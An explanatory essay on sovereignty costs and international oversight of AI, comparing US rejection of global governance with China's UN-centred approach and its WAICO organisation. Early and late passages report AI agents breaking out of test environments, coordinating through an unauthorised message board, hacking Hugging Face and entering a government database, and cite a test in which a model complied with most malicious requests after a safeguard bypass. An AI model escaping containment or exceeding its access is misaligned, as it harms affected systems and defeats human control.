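# Why states resist international oversight of AI, and which safety tasks they might delegate

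## What a state gives up when an international body oversees its AI

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a body set up by several states assesses, inspects or controls AI systems. States have built such bodies for nuclear material and chemical weapons. For AI, the United Nations has a scientific panel and a yearly discussion among governments, but no global body can enter an AI company's premises or order it to stop work.

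On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council considered whether an international body should oversee AI. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, had called a ministerial meeting on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. It argued that AI is a matter of peace and security because it makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Council had never before met specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The meeting followed an incident in July in which autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

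Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, according to *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026). Companies in these two countries develop nearly all frontier models, so if either country stayed out, an oversight body would not cover a large share of them.

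### Sovereignty cost

Governments hesitate to accept international oversight of AI because of what political scientists call sovereignty costs, the control, secrecy or freedom of action a state loses when it accepts an international obligation or an outside authority. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, quote Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who describe these costs as ranging from "simple differences in outcome on particular issues" to "more fundamental encroachments on state sovereignty".

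Abbott and Snidal (2000) distinguish hard from soft law along three dimensions. Obligation is how firmly a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how exactly it states what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they give someone else to interpret and apply it. Hard law is high on all three, while soft law is weaker on at least one. States often prefer soft law because it is easier to agree on, suits subjects that nobody yet understands well, and requires them to give up less sovereignty.

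A duty to report AI accidents can become more binding and precise without delegating more authority. "States should share information on serious incidents where appropriate" is low on obligation, precision and delegation. "Each party shall notify the secretariat within 72 hours when an AI agent enters a computer system without authorisation" is much higher on obligation and precision. But delegation stays low unless the secretariat may decide whether an event counts as a reportable incident, or may send someone to investigate.

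Bradley and Kelley concentrate on that third dimension. International delegation, as they define it, takes place when at least two states authorise an international body to take decisions or to act. A bare promise does not qualify, however strict it is. Advice that binds nobody does qualify, provided states authorised the body to give it. They distinguish eight kinds of authority:

- *research and advice*, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change;
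- *monitoring and enforcement*, which runs from voluntary reporting to compulsory inspections on a state's territory, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention;
- *regulatory* authority, to write administrative rules that fill the gaps in a treaty;
- *adjudicative* authority, to decide disputes;
- *legislative* authority, to amend treaties or issue binding directives, as the Security Council can;
- *agenda-setting*, *policy implementation* and *redelegation*, the last being the power to pass authority on to another body.

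How much a state gives up in any grant of authority depends on the grant's legal effect and the body's independence. That independence depends on the body's mandate, its members' supervision, its voting rules, its funding and how easily a state can leave. Precise terms bind the state more tightly, but they usually bind the body too. Bradley and Kelley attribute the Security Council's unusual reach partly to the vagueness of its trigger, a "threat to the peace". By the same logic, an AI treaty that allowed inspection wherever officials saw "unacceptable risk" would hand over more authority than one that specified an amount of computing power and listed the rooms an inspector could enter.

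Even an advisory body with little legal power can put public pressure on a state, so a government that dislikes such pressure has reason to be wary of one. The UN Committee against Torture can only comment on the reports that states send it, yet its call in May 2006 for the United States to close the Guantánamo Bay detention facility drew wide attention.

Despite these costs, delegation is common. Koremenos, working from a large sample of the UN's treaty collection, found that almost half of all international agreements delegate something, most often dispute settlement. States turn to outside bodies more when they face problems of enforcement and uncertainty, and when the parties are numerous and diverse. An AI agreement would have all of these features, but it would stand apart because it concerns security. Bradley and Kelley regard delegation on security as particularly costly because it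 touches the preservation of the state, although they add that the gains can be proportionately large when states manage it.

They also have a reservation about the term "sovereignty cost". Sovereign states make treaties as a matter of course, and an international body can give a state more control over what crosses its borders. For example, a government might want help controlling an AI agent that attacks foreign computers. The reservation is fair, but such gains can only offset the loss of sovereignty, not remove it. For AI, that loss has three parts, which behave quite differently.

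### Secrecy, decision power and advantage

A state loses secrecy when outsiders learn something that it or its companies had kept private. This can happen even under an agreement that leaves the state free to act as it likes, because inspectors with no power to give orders can still see confidential information. Loss of secrecy is also the least reversible of the losses, because inspectors will still know what they learned after a state withdraws from the treaty.

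A state loses decision power when someone else makes a choice the state used to make, or can block it. A body that sets a worldwide limit on the size of training runs takes a decision away from governments even if it inspects no facilities and learns no secrets. Russia's delegate defended this decision power at the September meeting. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that the delegate wanted each state to settle its AI controls at the national level. The delegate also wanted international dialogue to stay between governments and proceed by consensus, which means no state can be outvoted.

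International oversight can reduce a state's advantage over its rivals, and how much the state gives up depends on what it would have done without the restrictions. Bradley and Kelley compare Iran with the Dominican Republic, which accept in theory the same restrictions when they delegate authority to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites. The Dominican Republic had neither the means nor the wish to build nuclear weapons, so it gave up almost nothing, while Iran gave up a great deal. Similarly, a ceiling on training runs would take little from a country with no frontier developer, but the United States would give up whatever its companies would have built above the ceiling. Its lead would shrink even if every party complied, because followers could advance to the ceiling while the leader could not go past it.

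A remedy for one loss may therefore do nothing for another. Better technology might let inspectors confirm compliance while learning very little, which would satisfy a government worried only about its secrets. But it would not lessen a government's objections to outsiders making decisions or to the narrowing of its lead.

### What an overseer might ask to see

**Model weights** are the numbers that training produces and that a model runs on. Anyone who copies them has the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief avoids the cost of training and can train the copy further to remove its refusals to help with, say, a cyberattack. The danger therefore lies mainly in copying. An overseer can learn a good deal without access to the weights, by sending the model questions and reading the answers, but some tests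 require more. Testers have to retrain a model to find out what it could do without its safeguards. To study its internal workings, they have to read the values it computes while producing an answer. "Access to the model" can mean anything in this range, and the risk to the owner rises steeply as access increases.

**Training data** is the text, code, images and practice tasks a model learns from. Access to it would reveal which sources the developer used, in what proportions, and what it filtered out, and a competitor could imitate those choices without stealing any weights. The data may also include personal information, government records, or copyrighted works that the developer is fighting over in court. An overseer might still want access, for example to check whether a company had removed material on making pathogens more dangerous. The collections are too large to read in full, so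 in practice the overseer would ask for samples, search tools or the developer's records of what went in.

**Data centres** hold the chips on which developers train and run models. Inspectors who walk through one can see what kind of chips it has, how many, and how the operator has connected and cooled them. From this they can work out roughly how much computation a training run used:

computation = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of the peak achieved × time

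If 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, run at 40 per cent of their peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An inspector who knows the chip count and the dates has to guess only the share of the peak. A treaty body could use the result to check whether a state had kept under an agreed ceiling, and a rival could use it to estimate how large a model to expect. A visit can also expose the building's weak points, the business of other customers who rent the same machines, and the origin of the chips, which is sensitive for a country that obtains them despite another country's export controls.

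Classified military uses of AI are the hardest to open to oversight because even the existence of a system may be secret. Its data can reveal the satellite or informant that supplied it, and an enemy can use its test results to try to recreate the conditions in which a targeting system fails. A government that wants to show that a closed military site contains no forbidden training run has to let someone in or find another way to prove it. If it keeps all such sites closed, other states cannot tell whether any of them hides a forbidden run.

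### The tasks an international body could take on

"Oversight" covers several separate jobs, and a state could hand over some while keeping the rest. The table lists them, from scientific assessment to the power to halt a training run, and matches each to the closest kind of authority that Bradley and Kelley describe.

| Oversight task | What the international body would do | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|
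| Scientific assessment | Gather and weigh the evidence on what AI can do and what risks it carries | Research and advice |
| Common standards | Define terms and fix methods for measuring capabilities and risks | Research and advice, or regulatory if the standards bind |
| Incident notification | Receive reports of serious failures and attacks, and pass them on | Monitoring |
| Model testing | Test frontier models for dangerous abilities or loss of control | Monitoring |
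| Inspection | Visit data centres and check equipment and records | Monitoring, with entry to a state's territory |
| Licensing | Grant or refuse permission to train or release a model | Regulatory and enforcement |
| Halting a training run | Order a developer or a government to stop | Enforcement |

The grants of authority are ordered by how far the body reaches into what a state or company does. The order does not rank them by how much a state gives up, because the terms of a grant can matter more than its type. For example, a state could give up less by agreeing to inspections it may refuse than by accepting a vague, binding duty to report.

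Most of the requests that AI experts and executives made to the Security Council in September fall in the upper half of the table. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for warning of new vulnerabilities. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, suggested a duty to share the full traces of what AI agents do, which would reveal much more than a brief incident notice. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for measures further down the table, namely evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier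 models and check one another's commitments.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio also called for the licensing of frontier AI. A licence means little unless the issuer can refuse it, so much depends on who the issuer is. A national regulator would leave the power to decide with the state, whereas an international one would take a share of it. Xinhua's account of the four briefings contains no request for an international body that could halt a training run.

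### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two AI institutions are at the top of the table. The General Assembly created both in an August 2025 resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individual experts and not as delegates of their governments. Under the resolution, they are to publish a yearly report that summarizes existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and is relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others compare approaches and discuss cooperation, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

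In Bradley and Kelley's terms, the panel has only research-and-advice authority. It can publish on the July attack, as it did in a brief that the Center on International Cooperation describes, but it has no right to demand OpenAI's logs or visit a data centre. The Dialogue hardly counts as delegation. It resembles the Group of Seven summits, where leaders talk and may reach agreements but have given the summit no authority in advance.

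The resolution also limits both institutions to non-military AI. When the Dialogue opened in September 2025, the General Assembly's session kept to social, economic and scientific questions, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* notes. The Security Council had debated AI and warfare the day before. Excluding the uses that states guard most closely makes the panel easier for a military power to accept, but it also leaves the panel with no mandate to keep studying a company's general-purpose model once an army adopts it.

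## The United States position: national oversight and no global governance

The United States helped start the UN's work on AI before it came to oppose that work. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, without a vote. The Biden administration had drafted the resolution, and more than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it. That December, the United States held the presidency of the Security Council and convened a ministerial meeting on AI, which a United Nations notice called a "signature event" of the presidency. At the meeting, the British deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, 2024).

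The United States gave up no control by leading on the 2024 resolution, which encourages governments to write their own safeguards, covers only non-military AI, binds nobody and gives no institution any authority. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States became much less willing even to discuss common rules, because the new administration expects such discussions to end in rules that somebody else enforces.

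### From sponsor to opponent

The first sign of the change came at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Kratsios (2026) recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that Vice President J.D. Vance wanted to turn the conversation there "from safety to opportunity".

Kratsios presented the new position to the Security Council on 24 September 2025, saying that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, Washington held that the UN is the wrong place to manage the technology and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies.

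Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, thought Kratsios had misrepresented the UN's plans. "These are not top-down power grabs in terms of regulation," Gill said in NBC News's *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* (2025), adding that regulation would stay with sovereign states. Gill was right about the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue, which can only advise and talk. But a year later Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift" toward global governance, a concern about what those institutions might become. The United States has strong defences against this. It can refuse to sign any treaty, and as a permanent member of the Security Council it can veto the Council's binding decisions. But it cannot block a critical report or stop other governments from copying a UN recommendation into their own laws, which American companies would then have to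 obey abroad.

In February 2026 Kratsios led the US delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi, where he repeated that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He said AI could not lead to a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralized control" (AFP, *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House contrasts global governance with "real AI sovereignty" and promises to equip allies with advanced American technology.

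Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, developed this idea in June at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain. He said some governments want "digital sovereignty", meaning that they build and control every layer of the technology within their own borders. Helberg proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, which he defined as "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to pursue it through partnerships among free-market economies, and that he presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which says governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction".

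A state is usually called sovereign if no outsider can command it, but Helberg calls a state sovereign if its people can help to invent things, even when it depends on foreign suppliers for much of what they use. This definition suits an exporter of AI. The United States keeps the usual kind of sovereignty for itself by accepting no outside authority, and offers its partners Helberg's kind, along with American chips and models.

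Trump stated the position most bluntly at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, when he dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution. He likened warnings about AI to warnings about global warming, which he said had predicted that everyone would be dead within 12 years. Borenstein (2026) points out in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that the 2018 UN climate report Trump had in mind made no such prediction, and that the world has continued to warm.

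Kratsios spoke to the Security Council the next day and was more measured. He said worries about control of AI were no reason to pause its development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", and that America wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, contrast this with the position of Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, who wanted a single set of global standards.

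### The arguments against outside authority

The American case contains at least five arguments, and they don't all rule out the same kinds of oversight.

Trump's main argument is the race with China. He told the General Assembly that whoever masters the technology first wins, as Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. If he is right, anything that slows American companies more than Chinese ones could be very damaging, and a limit that applied equally to both countries would also favour the one that is behind. This is a serious argument against licences and limits on training, but a much weaker one against scientific assessment or accident reporting, neither of which need delay a model. The administration seems to accept this. Its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before Xi Jinping's state visit in September that the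 American and Chinese governments had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents.

American officials also fear that other states would capture an international body. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, says that international organisations have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct out of line with American values, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In the General Assembly each state has one vote, so a majority can pass a text over American objections, as it has done on AI. The strength of this objection depends on the body's voting rules. The United States can veto binding measures in the Security Council, and it could insist on consensus or weighted votes in any new agency.

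Helberg's objection to a "lens of restriction" and Kratsios's to "bureaucracies" rest on the broader claim that regulation slows innovation. That claim would count against a strict American regulator as much as an international one, so it doesn't explain why international regulation would be worse. One possible reason is that a global rule is harder to repeal when it turns out to be a mistake. But a company that sells in a hundred countries may prefer one set of standards to a hundred. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made roughly this point when he called for common global principles that would "unlock" AI's potential.

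The companies have not united behind the president. On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking developers to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access to their laboratories. According to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia thought the fears overblown. Leading companies may welcome rules that keep smaller rivals out, so their support doesn't prove that oversight would be a light burden. But it makes it harder to argue that the government is sparing the companies something they all dread.

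The democratic argument is that American voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who makes mistakes, but not an official of an international agency. Kratsios appealed to this idea in 2025 when he contrasted management by bureaucrats with the independence of nations. It is probably the most principled part of the case, and it applies to any international body that can give orders. But it assumes that elected officials are making the decisions. Bengio told the same meeting that humanity should be careful not to cede its "collective human and national sovereignty to companies", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). If a company alone decides how to test a dangerous model, voters have lost control of that decision even though no international body is involved.

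Military advantage matters at least as much, though the administration argues for it more plainly at home than at the UN. The Action Plan says the armed forces must adopt AI aggressively for the United States to remain the leading military power. Earlier American diplomacy also avoided binding limits. In 2023 the Biden administration launched an unenforceable political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which other states could endorse.

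The current US government will not accept limits on military use of AI, even from an American supplier. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Since the government has gone to court over a domestic company's conditions, it is unlikely to accept similar ones from foreign inspectors.

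### The two-thirds rule in the Senate

Even a president who wanted an AI treaty might fail to get one. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which means 67 votes when all 100 are present. Neither party normally holds 67 seats, so a treaty needs substantial support from both.

President Bill Clinton, for example, signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The treaty forbids all nuclear explosions and provides for a worldwide network of sensors and on-site inspections. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators in favour, 51 against and one voting "present". Opponents argued that other states could hide small explosions from the sensors, and that the United States might need to test its own warheads to make sure they worked. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several,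 including the United States and China, still have not.

Senators would raise both arguments again in a debate on an AI treaty. They would ask whether inspectors could detect a secret training run, and whether the United States might later need a capability it had promised not to build. Foreign governments know this history, and have reason to hesitate before making concessions to win an American signature on a treaty that the Senate may reject.

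In April 1997, however, the Senate consented by 74 votes to 26 to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. Republicans controlled the Senate then, as they did in 1999. The Senate attached many conditions, including one that forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside the country. A treaty with intrusive inspections can therefore win two thirds of the Senate, at least when it covers weapons that the United States has already decided to give up.

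Presidents can also avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majorities, or by concluding one on their own authority where existing law allows. Barack Obama used his own authority to join the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016. Trump has since withdrawn from it twice, which shows how little other states may be able to rely on such a commitment after an election. For an AI agreement with inspections, the government would probably also need a new statute to make private companies admit the inspectors.

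The test-ban treaty also shows that much international work can go on without the Senate's consent. Its sensor network has operated for years, and the United States hosts stations that feed data into it. By analogy, an administration could share AI incident reports or join joint model tests without a treaty.

### The White House Accord and federal testing

Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, highlighted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". Four days later, on 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an AI safety agreement consisting of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of any capability. An executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to use the term but did not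 change the legal definition of AI.

Under the Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before there are agreed standards to measure the companies against.

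This arrangement appeals to Washington because the companies open themselves to scrutiny without the United States conceding anything to another state. No foreign official learns where a data centre is or how a model works, and no foreign body can tell a company to stop. But the commitments are voluntary, so breaking one is not in itself illegal. Auditors hired by a company also have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, and governments rely on statutes and professional regulators to contain it.

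The government also tests models itself, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration founded as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, to look for dangerous capabilities and test the safeguards. The institute does for the United States much of what an international tester might do for all countries. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and gave it the additional job of helping to protect American companies from what the department considered unnecessary regulation by foreign governments.

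CAISI has no general power to forbid a release. In September, however, Trump wrote on his social network that his government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and he told the General Assembly that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Prosecutors usually act after someone has broken a law, though, and they don't examine models before release. The administration has also used less formal pressure, stalling the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Roytburg. The ability to hold up a product gives the executive real control over the companies, but how it uses that control depends on what the president wants at the time, which neither the public nor other governments can easily predict.

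### Developers beyond the reach of American law

National oversight does not reach developers in other countries. An auditor under the Accord can examine OpenAI but has no power under American law to examine DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. If a Chinese model helped someone make a pathogen or escaped its operators' control, strict supervision in California would not have prevented it. The News International reports that Bengio warned the Security Council in September 2026 of a danger that "none can contain alone".

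Other countries already have this problem with American companies. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australians do not elect the officials who oversee OpenAI, so the democratic argument for American control offers them little. If a Chinese company's agent entered an American database, Americans would be in the same position.

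The American case for national oversight rests on the country's lead in AI. If the most capable models are American, then the most dangerous ones are too, and American law applies to them. Export controls on chips are meant to preserve that lead, and sales of American systems abroad are meant to leave fewer customers for Chinese ones. This approach works only while the lead lasts, and only for dangers that appear first in the most capable models. Once a foreign competitor's model reaches the same dangerous ability, the lead has given the United States time to prepare defences but has not brought the competitor under supervision.

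The United States government can also examine some foreign models without anyone's permission. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could run the models itself and compare them with American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, against 8 per cent for the American reference models. The evaluation shows that one government can learn a great deal about a foreign system from outside, but CAISI could only warn people about the models and could not recall them. Nor can it test a model that a Chinese company keeps for internal use, which is where a loss of control might begin.

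The administration prefers to address the remaining danger by dealing directly with other governments. Helberg said in June that Washington saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues and was talking to allies about joint responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The administration has also opened a dialogue on AI with Beijing, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

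By making these contacts, the United States concedes that national oversight is not enough on its own. The remaining dispute is over whether states also need a common institution. Washington has a fair point here, since an international inspector could not enter a Chinese laboratory either unless China agreed. But a treaty might obtain that agreement by making access reciprocal. China is very unlikely to open its laboratories while American ones stay closed, so the United States cannot expect to inspect foreign developers if it refuses all inspection of its own.

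### What the November 2026 elections could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Committees could demand test results from the companies and ask officials how they enforce the Accord. Congress could also give CAISI more money or write the duty to hire an auditor into law.

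Legislation would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) nonetheless judges that strong AI laws have become much more likely.

The elections help international oversight far less. The president decides whether to negotiate, and the Senate can only consent to a treaty that a president has submitted. Trump's term runs until January 2029. Even if his successor wanted a treaty, it would almost certainly need Republican votes to reach two thirds of the Senate. The new majority may not want one either. The candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, all of which Congress can address without giving an international body any authority.

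## The Chinese position: a central role for the UN, with national sovereignty intact

China supports global governance of AI about as consistently as the United States opposes it. At the Security Council meeting on 24 September 2025 where Kratsios rejected such governance, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the world urgently needed a consensus on it (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). The next day, he called the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue a significant step forward (Ma, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). But neither institution can carry out inspections, so China could welcome both without deciding whether to let foreigners examine its laboratories.

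### What China asks for

Chinese policy starts from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2025) summarizes it as the idea that everyone should discuss and promote the governance of AI and share in its benefits. The Initiative itself calls for countries that supply AI products abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they supply, for governments to test systems and sort them by level of risk, and for developing countries to have a greater say. China also declared its support for discussions at the UN about a new international institution to govern AI. This declaration, which commits China only to discussions, is the closest the main Chinese texts come to proposing a global regulator.

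The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai in July 2025, applies the same ideas to 13 areas of work, including computing infrastructure, data, energy use and technical standards. On safety, it proposes testing for risks, sharing information about threats, and making emergency arrangements.

In July 2026 China submitted *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) to a new UN forum on the security of information technology. The paper covers cybersecurity in general as well as AI, and uses the term "digital sovereignty". *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) presents digital sovereignty as a new principle that follows the ministry's older one of cyber sovereignty. The state-run newspaper Global Times instead summed up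 the position paper as a call for "equal AI sovereignty" (Tao and Sun, 2026, *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*).

The paper does not define digital sovereignty, but says it entitles every country to choose its own path of AI development and which AI products to buy, without being forced to take sides. This is a looser idea than the "digital sovereignty" that Helberg criticised in June, which meant building every layer of the technology at home. Like Helberg's "innovation sovereignty", China's version suits an exporter, because a country that runs its public services on Chinese models would still count as sovereign, provided it had chosen them freely.

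Xi gave safety unusual prominence when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control, according to *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (习, 2026). In the same passage he criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above other countries' security. He did not name the United States, but its export controls on chips are the obvious target.

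Fu made the same case to the Security Council on 23 September. 尚 and 谭 report that he wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more representation for developing countries and closer alignment of national rules and standards. He said governments should work across borders on supervision and emergencies, and stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. He also asked them to be cautious with military AI, avoid an arms race, and leave the final decision to humans. In November, he told the Council that AI could help to keep the peace or make conflicts worse (People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)).

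The Xiong'an Vision of October 2026 supports all this but carries less authority. It came from a conference of politicians, academics and business people held by the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Nearly 400 people attended, according to Hu (2026), *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area*. The full text, in 求是网's *2026全球治理论坛（雄安）发布《论坛愿景文件》* (2026), calls for the UN to be the core platform for AI governance, for all countries to take part as equals, and for AI to remain under human control. The participants came from 97 countries and international organisations but were not negotiating on their behalf, and they thanked China warmly for its contributions. The document is better evidence of what China wants others to endorse than of what other governments have accepted.

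### The argument for the UN

China's main argument is about who writes the rules. At the Security Council meeting that the United States convened in December 2024, Fu said that AI was not "a cake for a small group of people" and that a small number of countries should not determine its governance (Zhang, 2024, *China's envoy*). Chinese officials often object to "small circles", meaning groups such as the US-led Pax Silica. In the position paper, China adds that governance by companies should not replace governance by states. If American companies and a few allied governments agree on rules among themselves instead of through the UN, most of the world will have no part in writing them.

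Recent events give this argument some support. On 12 June 2026 the US administration moved to block non-US residents from Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and the company abruptly suspended access to them worldwide, according to a Reuters report that Tao and Sun cite. A foreign hospital or ministry that relied on one of these models would have lost it because of a decision its own government had no say in. China can offer such customers models whose weights they can download and keep.

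The argument is weaker when applied to China's own conduct. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai conference, Johanna Costigan points to Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and in traditional Chinese characters to reduce its dependence on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort, despite what it says about respecting other cultures.

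China also gives up very little by preferring the UN, where it has the same veto over binding decisions as the United States. It is also hard to see how a global body could restrain a dangerous project while every country keeps the right to choose its own path of AI development. Xi's answer is a global framework that has broad consensus. A state can consent to limits on its freedom and remain sovereign, but if the framework needs every state's agreement, the state with the most dangerous project can hold it up.

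### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 at a ceremony attended by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The signatories included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brings the total to at least 34 signatories,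 which do not include the United States.

The organisation's two organs are a Council of all the members, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* adds that the Council may admit observers. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that two thirds of the members must be present and that they try to reach consensus. If every effort to do so fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 34 members, 23 would make a quorum and 16 votes could then carry a decision, which is fewer than half of the membership.

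On paper, China can be outvoted in an organisation that it founded and hosts. This is a real concession, though its value depends on what the Council may decide. The RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. In Bradley and Kelley's terms, these are mostly advice and agenda-setting, and would become regulatory only if the standards bound the members. None of the published accounts of the agreement mentions a power to inspect a data centre, test a member's model, license a developer or stop a training run. Russia signed the agreement in July but insisted on consensus at the Security Council in September, so it presumably saw little danger in being outvoted at WAICO.

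For many members, the attraction is practical help. Xi announced 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres for groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. China made these commitments itself, and WAICO does not require them. China also backs a group of states at the UN that promotes AI training and infrastructure. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) said the group exists because governance needs to keep pace with the technology.

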